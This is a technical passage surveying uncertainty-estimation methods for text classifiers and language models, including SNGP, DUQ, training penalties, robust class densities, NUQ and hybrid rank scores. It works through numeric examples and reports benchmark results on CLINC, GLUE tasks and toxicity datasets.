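The covariance defined above caps the variance at 1, so a variance of 100 is not possible. At that cap, a logit of 8 still gives a probability of 0.9989. The 2022 version multiplies the covariance by an adjustable amplitude, which developers choose by minimizing log loss on held-out familiar data. Liu and colleagues found that the amplitude hardly affected the detection of unfamiliar inputs, probably because multiplying every variance by a constant leaves their order unchanged. But the order of the probabilities can change. Suppose one text has a logit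 of 2 and a variance of 0.01, and another has a logit of 8 and a variance of 1. The first is more uncertain, with a probability of 0.88 against 0.9989. If both variances are 100 times as large, the second is more uncertain, at 0.78 against 0.84. The amplitude therefore sets how much distance from the data affects uncertainty relative to closeness to the boundary, and familiar data alone provide little basis for choosing it.

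### Demands on the features

The layer measures distance in h, so it would fail under feature collapse. Liu and colleagues therefore paired it with spectral normalization. On the two-moons data, a deep network with the new layer but without spectral normalization was still confident in many places far from the training points, while the full method came close to an exact Gaussian process.

They normalized only one layer of BERT because they judged that pre-training on masked words had already taught the transformer to preserve distances well, and that further constraints might harm its predictions.

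SNGP is also sensitive to the scale of the features. If texts had 768 independent Gaussian features with variance 1, two texts would typically be about 39 units apart, and the covariance between them would be practically zero. Even familiar texts would then count as far from one another. The Mahalanobis distance adapts to the spread of the features, but SNGP relies on training, rescaled feature vectors and a well-chosen kernel width for related texts to count as close.

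### Detecting unsupported requests

Liu and colleagues tested SNGP with BERT on CLINC, the collection of dialog requests in 150 intents. The table gives averages over ten runs. Calibration error covers supported and unsupported requests together, and AUROC measures detection of the unsupported ones.

| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC | Milliseconds per request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
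| Ordinary BERT | 96.5% | 0.024 | 0.897 | 10 |
| New output layer only | 95.9% | 0.075 | 0.941 | 19 |
| SNGP | 96.6% | 0.014 | 0.969 | 17 |
| Monte Carlo dropout, 10 runs | 96.1% | 0.021 | 0.938 | 86 |
| Ensemble of 10 networks | 97.5% | 0.013 | 0.964 | 84 |

SNGP matched the ensemble on calibration and detection in about a fifth of the running time, and was at least as accurate as ordinary BERT. Used alone, the new output layer improved detection but tripled the calibration error.

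The comparison is confounded because SNGP trained for 40 passes over the data and ordinary BERT for 150, at different learning rates. The result also does not show that detection needs a new output layer, since the distance score did at least as well on CLINC with the ordinary fine-tuned BERT of Ren and colleagues. Unlike the distance score, SNGP's score comes from the class probabilities, so it might also rank errors on familiar requests, but Liu and colleagues did not test that.

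On images, the class probabilities were not even SNGP's best detector. The 2020 image experiments used a different score, the Dempster-Shafer metric:

u = K / (K + sum over classes of exp(logit))

With two classes, the score u is 0.5 for logits of 0 and 0 but 0.007 for logits of 5 and 5, although both pairs give even class probabilities. Like the energy score, u depends on the overall level of the logits. For a network trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on house numbers, u had an AUROC of 0.984, compared with 0.960 for SNGP's largest class probability and 0.946 for an ordinary network's. But u is low when both logits are high and equal, so it misses ambiguous inputs. It is therefore better at detecting unfamiliar inputs but worse at detecting errors on familiar ones.

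### Ranking errors on familiar text

Vazhentsev and colleagues included SNGP in their 2022 comparison of uncertainty scores on small training sets. The table shows areas under the risk-coverage curve for ELECTRA (lower is better), with standard deviations across six seeds in parentheses.

| Task | Softmax | SNGP | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| MRPC | 22.3 (8.1) | 14.5 (2.5) | 13.7 (1.3) |
| SST-2 | 17.9 (3.8) | 16.1 (4.2) | 13.1 (2.6) |
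| CoLA | 49.5 (3.7) | 52.0 (1.9) | 41.7 (1.5) |
| CoNLL-2003, by word | 6.1 (0.6) | 56.4 (23.0) | 10.3 (3.6) |
| CoNLL-2003, by sentence | 18.8 (3.4) | 44.8 (11.0) | 17.1 (5.1) |

SNGP did better than softmax on MRPC, by a little over twice the standard error. It also did better on SST-2, but by less than the standard error, and it did slightly worse on CoLA. The plain distance score, which needs no change to the network, had a smaller area than SNGP on every task. So on these datasets, combining distance with the class probabilities gave no advantage over distance alone.

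SNGP failed on CoNLL-2003, where the model labels words as parts of names. Its area, computed by word, was nine times that of softmax, and its share of prediction pairs in the wrong order was 0.60%, compared with 0.10% for softmax. Vazhentsev and colleagues suggest that SNGP works better for classifying whole texts than for labeling sequences. That can't be the full explanation, because softmax and distance also score one word at a time and neither failed so badly. Results varied widely between seeds, which suggests that training was unstable.

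The variance formula could also be the cause. Most words in a news article are obviously not names, so the classifier is almost certain about them in training, and they barely reduce the variance. Words with debatable labels reduce it much more. If the ranking relied on the variance, many obvious words would rank as more uncertain than the debatable ones. Vazhentsev and colleagues mention SNGP's posterior variance but not its shrunken logits, so we may learn little from their results about the combined probability.

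### DUQ, an earlier kernel method

A few months before SNGP, van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2020), in *Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network*, had replaced the softmax layer altogether. Their method, deterministic uncertainty quantification (DUQ), learns a centroid e_c and a weight matrix W_c for each class and computes

K_c = exp(−‖W_c h − e_c‖² / (2nσ²))

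where n is the length of the centroid vector and σ sets the width. The prediction is the class with the largest K_c, and a small largest value signals uncertainty. The values need not add up to one, so a contract can be far from both positive and negative, which a softmax layer can't express.

Training pushes K_c toward 1 for the correct class and toward 0 for the others, while the centroids follow a moving average of their classes' vectors. To prevent feature collapse, a penalty keeps the slope of the summed kernel values with respect to the input close to 1. *Nonparametric Uncertainty Quantification for Single Deterministic Neural Network* (2022) reports that DUQ, used as a baseline, failed to reach reasonable quality with a larger network on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, and attributes this to the penalty. After switching to spectral normalization, the researchers could train the network with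 careful tuning. In tests by Liu and colleagues on CLINC, DUQ had an accuracy of 96.0%, a calibration error of 0.059 and an AUROC of 0.917. It was better than ordinary BERT at detection but worse at calibration.

DUQ can represent an ambiguous text in two ways. If many texts are ambiguous between the classes, training can place the centroids close together and put those texts near both. For a text with a 55% chance of a positive label, the best values are then 0.55 for positive and 0.45 for negative. If the centroids are far apart, a text between them has small values for both classes, as a contract would. Van Amersfoort and colleagues write that DUQ captures both kinds of uncertainty but that they have no formal way to tell them apart. The *probly* package accordingly lists DUQ's score only as total uncertainty.

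### Whether to separate the two uncertainties

Mukhoti and colleagues argue that both methods confuse ambiguous inputs with unfamiliar ones. In DUQ, the kernel falls off so fast with distance that an ambiguous input between two centroids looks as distant as an unfamiliar one. In SNGP, the division merges the logit and the variance into one probability. A familiar review with a logit of 1.26 and no variance gets a probability of 0.78, and so does an unfamiliar contract with a logit of 8 and a variance of 100. Sampling the logits could in theory separate uncertainty due to ambiguity from uncertainty due to unfamiliarity, but Mukhoti and colleagues point out that this requires the covariance between classes, which SNGP doesn't model.

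The distinction between unfamiliar and ambiguous text matters when the two need different treatment. A developer choosing which texts to label next should prefer contracts to mixed reviews, because labeling more mixed reviews would do little to improve the classifier's predictions on them. A monitor that counts unfamiliar texts should not raise an alarm over ambiguous ones. In Mukhoti and colleagues' image tests, keeping the scores separate also improved detection of unfamiliar images. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and house numbers as the unfamiliar data, the AUROC was 0.979 for feature density, 0.940 for SNGP's entropy and 0.944 for the entropy of an ordinary network.

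The objection applies more to SNGP's final probabilities than to its output layer, which computes the variance before combining it with the logit. Liu and colleagues plotted this variance separately on toy data and found that the probabilities followed the class boundary more closely than the variance did. A developer could keep the variance as a second score, although the factor p_i(1 − p_i) makes it depend on more than distance.

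The split is arguably unnecessary for rejection, because an operator who sends doubtful texts to a person needs to know the chance that each label is wrong, whatever the reason. Liu and colleagues come close to this argument in the 2022 paper, where they call distance from the boundary and distance from the training data equally important and note that SNGP's probabilities incorporate both. They recommend distance from the boundary for finding ambiguous texts when all inputs are familiar, and distance from the training data when unfamiliar inputs are likely and errors are dangerous.

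The reply is right about what the operator needs, but SNGP's total estimates it well only if the method weights the two parts correctly. Splitting the probability evenly among K classes implies an accuracy of 1/K on unfamiliar text. For a two-class film-review classifier that is 50%, which is too high for contracts and far too low for the Yelp reviews that Arora, Huang and He tested. The largest class probability for a contract also can't fall below 0.5, so a contract can never rank as more doubtful than a perfectly ambiguous review, even though the contract's label is certain to be wrong.

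With 150 intents, an even split gives each intent a probability of 0.7%, so an unsupported request can rank as much more uncertain than a supported one whose probability is split between two intents. Variance also has a larger effect when there are more classes. In the two-class table, a variance of 10 reduces the probability for a logit of 8 only to 0.97. If one intent has a logit of 8 and the other 149 have logits of 0, the same variance reduces the top probability from 0.95 to 0.20. SNGP should therefore work better on intent detection than on MRPC, SST-2 or CoLA, which have two classes each. The published results fit this, although they come from different studies and measure different tasks.

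A single mean and variance also can't represent several conflicting explanations of the same data. Gillis and Trappenberg attribute this limitation to both SNGP and DUQ. An ensemble whose networks disagree about the contract would preserve those explanations. Gillis and Trappenberg consider the single-network methods attractive mainly where speed is critical, and they cite evidence that their reliability depends on the choice of architecture and training.

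## Training penalties and class-specific densities

Spectral normalization and Gaussian-process layers alter the network. Developers can instead keep the network and add a penalty to the training loss that arranges the feature vectors to suit an uncertainty score. They can also leave training unchanged and fit a more careful density to the trained network's features.

### A penalty that tightens the classes

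The distance score catches boundary errors when the classes are tight and far apart. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Mitigating Uncertainty in Document Classification*, proposed a penalty that trains for this arrangement directly, although they wanted it for Monte Carlo dropout. They measure how far apart two texts are by the average squared difference between their d features:

D(h, h′) = ‖h − h′‖² / d

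The penalty, which training adds to the cross-entropy loss, is

sum over classes c of [pull(c) + λ × sum over other classes k of push(c, k)]

Here pull(c) is the average of D over all pairs of texts in class c, and push(c, k) is the average of max(0, m − D) over all pairs with one text from c and one from k. A pair from different classes adds nothing to push(c, k) once its D reaches the margin m. Zhang and colleagues set λ to 0.1.

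For example, a batch might contain four film reviews with two features each. Two positive reviews are at (2, 0) and (2, 2), a clearly negative one is at (−2, 0), and a mixed one labeled negative is at (0, 0). D is 2 for the positive pair and 2 for the negative pair, so the pull terms add up to 4. With a margin of 5, the clearly negative review is far enough from both positive ones, but the mixed review falls short by 3 for the review at (2, 0) and by 1 for the one at (2, 2). The average shortfall over the four positive-negative pairs is 1. Each pair of classes appears twice in the formula, so the push term adds 2 × 0.1 × 1 = 0.2, and the total penalty is 4.2.

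If the network mapped all four reviews to the same point, the pull would be zero and the push would be 2 × 0.1 × 5 = 1, so the penalty would fall from 4.2 to 1 even though both classes would have the same features. Only the cross-entropy loss prevents this. Shrinking all the features by the same factor also lowers the pull but leaves every Mahalanobis distance unchanged. The penalty helps the distance score only if the classes get tighter relative to the gap between them.

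Zhang and colleagues tested the penalty with a convolutional network on 20 Newsgroups. Without the penalty, rejecting the 30% of posts with the highest dropout uncertainty raised accuracy on the rest from 75.8% to 85.1%, a 38% drop in the error rate. With it, accuracy rose from 78.1% to 89.2%, a 51% drop, so the penalty seems to have improved the uncertainty ranking as well as the classifier. On IMDb reviews the difference was small, with accuracies of 95.7% and 96.1% after the same share of rejections.

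They report only a trivial improvement with BERT. Fine-tuned transformers may already have much of what the penalty is meant to produce, such as the tightly clustered classes that Podolskiy and colleagues found in RoBERTa.

### A penalty on confident errors

Xin, Tang and colleagues (2021), in *The Art of Abstention*, left the features alone and penalized the ranking itself. If s is the largest class probability for a text, their penalty is

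sum over pairs (i, j), with i classified wrongly and j correctly, of max(0, s_i − s_j)²

Suppose a batch contains one wrong prediction with s = 0.9 and three correct ones with s = 0.6, 0.8 and 0.95. Pairing the wrong prediction with the first two correct ones adds 0.3² and 0.1² to the penalty, and pairing it with the third adds nothing, so the total is 0.10. Training lowers this total by making the network less confident in the wrong prediction and more confident in the two correct ones with lower scores.

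In their 2022 paper, Vazhentsev and colleagues restated the formula with the error indicator defined as 1 for a correct prediction. Taken literally, this would penalize only the pair with the correct prediction at 0.95, because that prediction is more confident than the error. The definition is probably a mistake in the text, since the penalty improved the softmax score's ranking on two of their tasks with both models.

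The penalty is zero for any batch without errors, and a large network eventually classifies nearly all its training texts correctly. Xin and colleagues therefore tried a second version that uses how often the network has misclassified each text so far in training. This version compares the fifth of the batch that has been misclassified most often with the rest, so the penalty can still apply to a difficult text that the network has just learned to classify.

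With the first version, the softmax score's area under the risk-coverage curve fell from 33.8 to 31.2 for BERT-base on MRPC, the paraphrase task, and from 111.9 to 100.1 on QNLI, where the model judges whether a sentence answers a question. The second version did slightly better on MRPC (30.3) but worse than no penalty on QNLI (113.9). Xin and colleagues report these results without standard deviations, which matters most on MRPC because its test set is small.

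### Effects on the distance score

Neither penalty was designed for the distance score, but Vazhentsev and colleagues tried both with it in 2022, on the same small training sets they used to test spectral normalization. The table gives areas for ELECTRA (lower is better), averaged over six seeds. Only the distance columns use the normalized layer.

| Task | Distance | With metric penalty | With confident-error penalty | Softmax | With metric penalty | With confident-error penalty |
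|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MRPC | 13.44 | 12.04 | 14.41 | 22.32 | 18.39 | 14.62 |
| SST-2 | 11.77 | 12.05 | 12.32 | 17.93 | 16.90 | 14.56 |
| CoLA | 40.07 | 39.37 | 37.82 | 49.48 | 44.54 | 56.97 |
| CoNLL-2003, by word | 7.21 | 6.90 | 6.95 | 6.08 | 6.51 | 6.84 |
| CoNLL-2003, by sentence | 17.29 | 17.02 | 17.76 | 18.81 | 20.32 | 21.31 |

The metric penalty (Zhang and colleagues' method) improved the distance score most on MRPC, and the confident-error penalty improved it most on CoLA. Both made it slightly worse on SST-2. The gain on MRPC is about 1.9 standard errors and the gain on CoLA is about 1.2, so neither would be convincing alone.

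There is some further support for the improvements on both MRPC and CoLA. On MRPC, the share of prediction pairs in the wrong order fell from 1.85% to 1.56%, a drop of about three standard errors. Higher accuracy probably doesn't explain this, because the networks with and without the penalty trained on almost the same schedule and the one with it was slightly less accurate on validation data (84.5% against 85.8%). On CoLA, the confident-error penalty also helped the normalized distance score with DeBERTa, reducing the area from 52.5 to 49.5, but it made the unnormalized distance score slightly worse with both models.

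The strength of the metric penalty varied so much between tasks that the results hardly come from a single method. The normalized network had a margin of 0.01 on MRPC and 10 on SST-2. With a margin of 0.01, the penalty stopped pushing two texts from different classes apart once their features differed by about 0.1 each. The team chose these settings to maximize validation accuracy, and choosing them to improve error ranking might have given different results.

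The confident-error penalty improved the softmax score more. On MRPC it reduced ELECTRA's area by a third, almost to the distance score's level, and lowered the standard deviation across seeds from 8.1 to 1.6. On SST-2 it closed more than half the gap between the two scores. The gains were smaller with DeBERTa, and on CoLA the penalty made the softmax score worse with both models. Where the penalty works, a developer who wants only to find errors on familiar text could get most of the distance score's advantage without computing distances.

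### Whether tighter classes hide unfamiliar text

The pull term penalizes all variation within a class, including variation unrelated to the label. Suppose one feature records the length of a text. Film reviews vary in length, so the network can lower the penalty by shrinking this feature, but the same feature may also distinguish a long contract from a review.

Shrinking a feature doesn't by itself change its contribution to the squared distance, because the fitted variance shrinks too. If length has a variance of 4 among reviews and the contract is 10 units from their mean, length contributes 100/4 = 25, and dividing it by 100 doesn't change that. But if the developer then adds 0.001 to every variance, as in the correction that Talur and colleagues used for small samples, the contribution falls to 0.01/0.0014, or about 7. If the network removes the feature, the contribution is zero and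 no density estimate can recover it.

Vazhentsev and colleagues' 2022 experiments can't show whether this happens, because they measured only how well the scores ranked errors. Results from ordinary fine-tuning are mildly reassuring. Fine-tuning tends to tighten classes, yet it greatly improved the distance score's detection of unsupported requests in BERT tests by Ren and colleagues. A further penalty could still do harm by removing variation that cross-entropy leaves in place.

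Xin and colleagues ran a test that comes closer to unfamiliar text, but it used the confident-error penalty, not the metric penalty. They made two-class versions of Multi-NLI and SST-5, with some test items that fit neither class. Judging by the sizes of the training sets, they removed such items from training. On the Multi-NLI version, the confident-error penalty reduced the softmax score's area from 1,645 to 1,562 for BERT-base and from 1,861 to 1,477 for BERT-large, so it did not make softmax worse on a mixture of ordinary errors and items with no right answer. But this penalty doesn't pull the features of a class together, and the unfamiliar items came from the same source as the familiar ones, so the test doesn't show how the metric penalty would affect results on contracts.

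### A robust Gaussian for each class

The other approach is to improve the density estimate. *Detection of Word Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (Yoo, Jang and colleagues, 2022) introduces robust density estimation to find texts in which an attacker has replaced a few words to change the classifier's answer. The paper identifies two problems with fitting an ordinary Gaussian to BERT and RoBERTa features.

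Some directions in the feature space have almost no variance. Yoo and colleagues found covariance matrices whose smallest eigenvalues were around 10⁻¹². Moving just 0.001 in such a direction adds a million to the squared distance, so numerical errors can dominate the score. They therefore reduce the features to 100 dimensions with kernel principal component analysis. Ordinary principal component analysis keeps the directions of greatest variance, and the kernel version does the same after a nonlinear transformation based on each text's similarity to the training texts.

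The other problem is outliers in the training data, which widen the fitted Gaussian until they no longer look unusual. The minimum covariance determinant method looks for the subset of training texts, by default just over half of them, whose covariance matrix has the smallest determinant. The determinant measures how much space the fitted ellipsoid fills, so this subset is the densest part of the class.

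With one feature and training values of 1, 2, 3, 5 and 20, the full sample has a mean of 6.2 and a variance of 49.4, so a new text at 8 has a squared distance of only 0.07. Trimming the sample to its tightest three values, 1, 2 and 3, gives a mean of 2 and a variance of 0.67, which raises the new text's squared distance to 54. But it also raises the squared distance of the training text at 5 to 13.5, so trimming can make ordinary members of a class look suspicious.

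Yoo and colleagues tested the method on 30 combinations of dataset, attack and model, and it had the highest AUROC in 29. For BERT on SST-2 under the TextFooler attack, an ordinary Gaussian fit had an AUROC of 0.80. Reducing the dimensions raised it to 0.86, and trimming raised it to 0.88. At a threshold that rejected 10% of normal texts, the full method caught 66% of the altered texts, compared with 33% for the ordinary fit.

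These attacks stop as soon as the prediction flips, so the altered text usually ends up just across the class boundary. When the attacker kept changing words until the text was well inside the wrong class, the AUROC for BERT on IMDb reviews fell from 0.977 to 0.947. A density score can therefore detect texts near a boundary if few training texts lie there, but it has more difficulty with texts deep in the wrong class. But altered texts also contain odd word choices, which may make their features unusual wherever they land.

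### Separate covariances near a boundary

Vazhentsev and colleagues included robust density estimation in their 2023 experiments on ambiguous tasks. They say it ranks errors well because it uses a covariance matrix for each class, which makes it suitable for identifying boundaries.

The reasoning works when classes are elongated in different directions, like the spokes that Kamoi and Kobayashi described. Suppose one class is centered at (3, 0) with a variance of 4 along the first axis and 0.25 along the second, and the other is centered at (0, 3) with these variances swapped. Averaging the two covariances gives a shared variance of 2.125 in both directions. The midpoint (1.5, 1.5) lies in the gap between the classes, but under the shared covariance its squared distance from each class is 2.1, close to the average of 2 for a class's own members. With separate covariances, its squared distance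 from each class is 9.6, which fewer than 1% of a class's members exceed.

Separate covariances alone can't explain the advantage of robust estimation. The density score of Mukhoti and colleagues also has one covariance per class, but it ranked errors worse than the ordinary distance score on ParaDetox, ToxiGen and Jigsaw with both models. Robust estimation did better than the distance score in all six comparisons. The reduction to 100 dimensions and the trimming probably contributed, but the experiments don't separate their effects from each other or from that of the separate covariances.

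The table shows each method's area divided by softmax's area for the same model, so values below 1 mean the method ranked errors better than softmax did.

| Dataset | ELECTRA, distance | ELECTRA, robust | BERT, distance | BERT, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ParaDetox | 0.44 | 0.33 | 0.48 | 0.39 |
| ToxiGen | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| Jigsaw | 0.90 | 0.83 | 1.29 | 1.02 |
| Twitter | 1.03 | 1.20 | 1.04 | 1.15 |
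| ImplicitHate | 1.02 | 1.03 | 0.97 | 1.01 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 1.01 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| SST-5 | 1.03 | 1.01 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Amazon | 1.33 | 1.63 | 1.26 | 1.56 |

Robust estimation beats softmax in eight of the 16 comparisons, the same number as the distance score. It mostly makes the good results better and the bad results worse. On ParaDetox it lowers ELECTRA's area from 27.2 with softmax to 9.0, but on Amazon it raises the area from 3,529 to 5,759. The latter is equivalent to an average error rate of about 19% among accepted predictions, roughly halfway between softmax and random rejection.

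Amazon's five grades form a continuous scale, which may explain the failure. A review between "very positive" and "neutral" belongs in the middle of the "positive" class, so there is no gap between the classes for separate covariances to reveal. Trimming could make the problem worse by raising the scores of clear but unusual reviews, like the training text at 5 in the example. A better density can't solve this, because it still doesn't measure how mixed the nearby labels are.

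The changes might even weaken the detection of unfamiliar text, which the 2023 experiments did not test separately. In the kernel transformation, a text far from all the training texts has a similarity close to zero to every one of them. All such texts therefore end up at nearly the same point and get nearly the same score, whether they are distant or very distant.

### Both uncertainties from one kernel estimate

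*Nonparametric Uncertainty Quantification for Single Deterministic Neural Network* takes the labels of neighboring training texts into account. Its method, NUQ, gives each training text a weight that falls with its distance from the new text. The weighted share of neighbors in each class estimates the class probabilities, and the total weight estimates the density. With two classes and an estimated probability η of a positive label, the total uncertainty is

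min(η, 1 − η) + 2√(2/π) × τ, with τ² = (C/N) × η(1 − η) / p(h)

where N is the number of training texts, p(h) the density and C a constant that depends on the weighting. The first term is the chance of error that would remain even if η were exactly right. The second comes from the error in estimating η. A wrong estimate can raise the chance of a wrong label by at most twice its distance from the true value, and τ is the approximate standard deviation of that distance. The factor √(2/π) converts a standard deviation into an average absolute error.

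If the method simply counts the n training texts within a fixed radius, the formula simplifies to τ² = η(1 − η)/n, the usual sampling variance of a proportion. The table applies this to four invented texts.

| Text | Neighbors | Share positive | First term | Second term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear review | 100 | 98% | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Mixed review | 100 | 55% | 0.45 | 0.08 | 0.53 |
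| Contract with mixed neighbors | 3 | 67% | 0.33 | 0.43 | 0.77 |
| Contract with positive neighbors | 3 | 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The total ranks the mixed review and the first contract above the clear review, as a single score for both kinds of failure should. The last row shows a weakness in the second term, which multiplies rarity by ambiguity and so is zero whenever all the neighbors have the same label, however few or distant they are. Smooth weights over many neighbors make an exact zero less likely, but the published algorithm saves time by using only the nearest ones.

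The paper proves that a closely related rule for rejecting texts approaches the best possible rule as the training set grows, provided that the neighborhoods shrink but still contain more and more texts. This condition is hard to meet with hundreds of features. A neighborhood nine tenths as wide as the data in each of 768 directions fills only about 10⁻³⁵ of the space. Real features vary mainly in far fewer directions, which makes the problem less severe.

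The researchers tested NUQ with ELECTRA on small fractions of text datasets. With 1% of CoLA's training data, the density score of Mukhoti and colleagues was much worse than softmax at ranking errors, while NUQ was at least as good as softmax. On SST-2, NUQ was clearly better than softmax with very little data, but all the methods performed similarly with 1.5% of the training data. NUQ also detected unsupported requests in CLINC and ROSTD better than the density score, which sometimes failed to beat softmax. The researchers attribute the density score's weaker results to its Gaussian assumption, which suits small samples poorly.

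However, the researchers used only the second term to detect unfamiliar inputs. Both tasks therefore used the same kernel estimate, but the experiments don't show how well the total detects unfamiliar text, or whether one threshold on the total would catch both contracts and mixed reviews.

### Distances as inputs to a regression

A generated answer has no fixed set of classes to measure distances from. *Token-Level Density-Based Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Eliciting Truthfulness of Large Language Models* (Vazhentsev, Rvanova and colleagues, 2025) reports that earlier methods that scored whole answers by density did much worse than trivial baselines at deciding which answers to reject. The paper's method measures a distance for every token and uses a regression to weight the distances.

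They start with prompts and a model's answers, each graded for quality. They fit one centroid and one covariance matrix at each layer of the model, using only tokens from answers above a quality threshold. For a new answer, they compute every token's Mahalanobis distance at each layer and average over the tokens to get one number per layer. These numbers are strongly correlated, so they use principal component analysis to reduce them to ten. A linear regression then predicts the answer's quality from the ten numbers and the probability that the model assigned to the whole answer. Distances would look too small on the data used to fit the centroids, so they fit the regression on a separate part of the graded data.

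The team tested the method on eleven datasets, covering summaries, questions and school mathematics, with Llama and Gemma models of 8 and 9 billion parameters. They report substantial improvements over existing methods and good results on kinds of text that were not used to fit the regression.

This success doesn't show that density alone can measure error. The reference set uses tokens chosen from good answers, so the distance measures how much a new answer differs from good ones, as well as how unfamiliar it is. The regression adds more information about correctness, because it learns from graded answers which layers' distances go with poor quality. It could even learn to predict higher quality when some of the distances are large. The method therefore requires graded answers, which the ordinary distance score doesn't.

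### Mixing the ranks of two scores

Vazhentsev and colleagues concluded in 2023 that density-based scores can't cover all likely errors on ambiguous tasks. Their method, hybrid uncertainty quantification (HUQ), combines a distance score with a softmax score, using ranks to put them on the same scale. If a text's distance score is above a threshold, its final score is (1 − α) times its distance rank plus α times its softmax rank, both among all the texts in a reference set. If the distance is below the threshold, only softmax counts. Such a text keeps its softmax rank among all the reference texts if its softmax score is very high. Otherwise it is ranked only among those with small distances, which gives it a lower number. For example, if 150 of 1,000 reference texts have small distances, a new text in the middle of that group by softmax gets a rank of about 75. The team chose α and both thresholds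 on a fifth of the training data, using the area under the risk-coverage curve. With the ordinary distance score, HUQ had a smaller area than either score alone on six of the eight datasets for each model, although some of the differences were tiny. On Amazon, where the distance score failed, HUQ only matched softmax, with an area of 3,551 for ELECTRA. HUQ added less than 5% to the running time, while the ensemble used for comparison added 400%.
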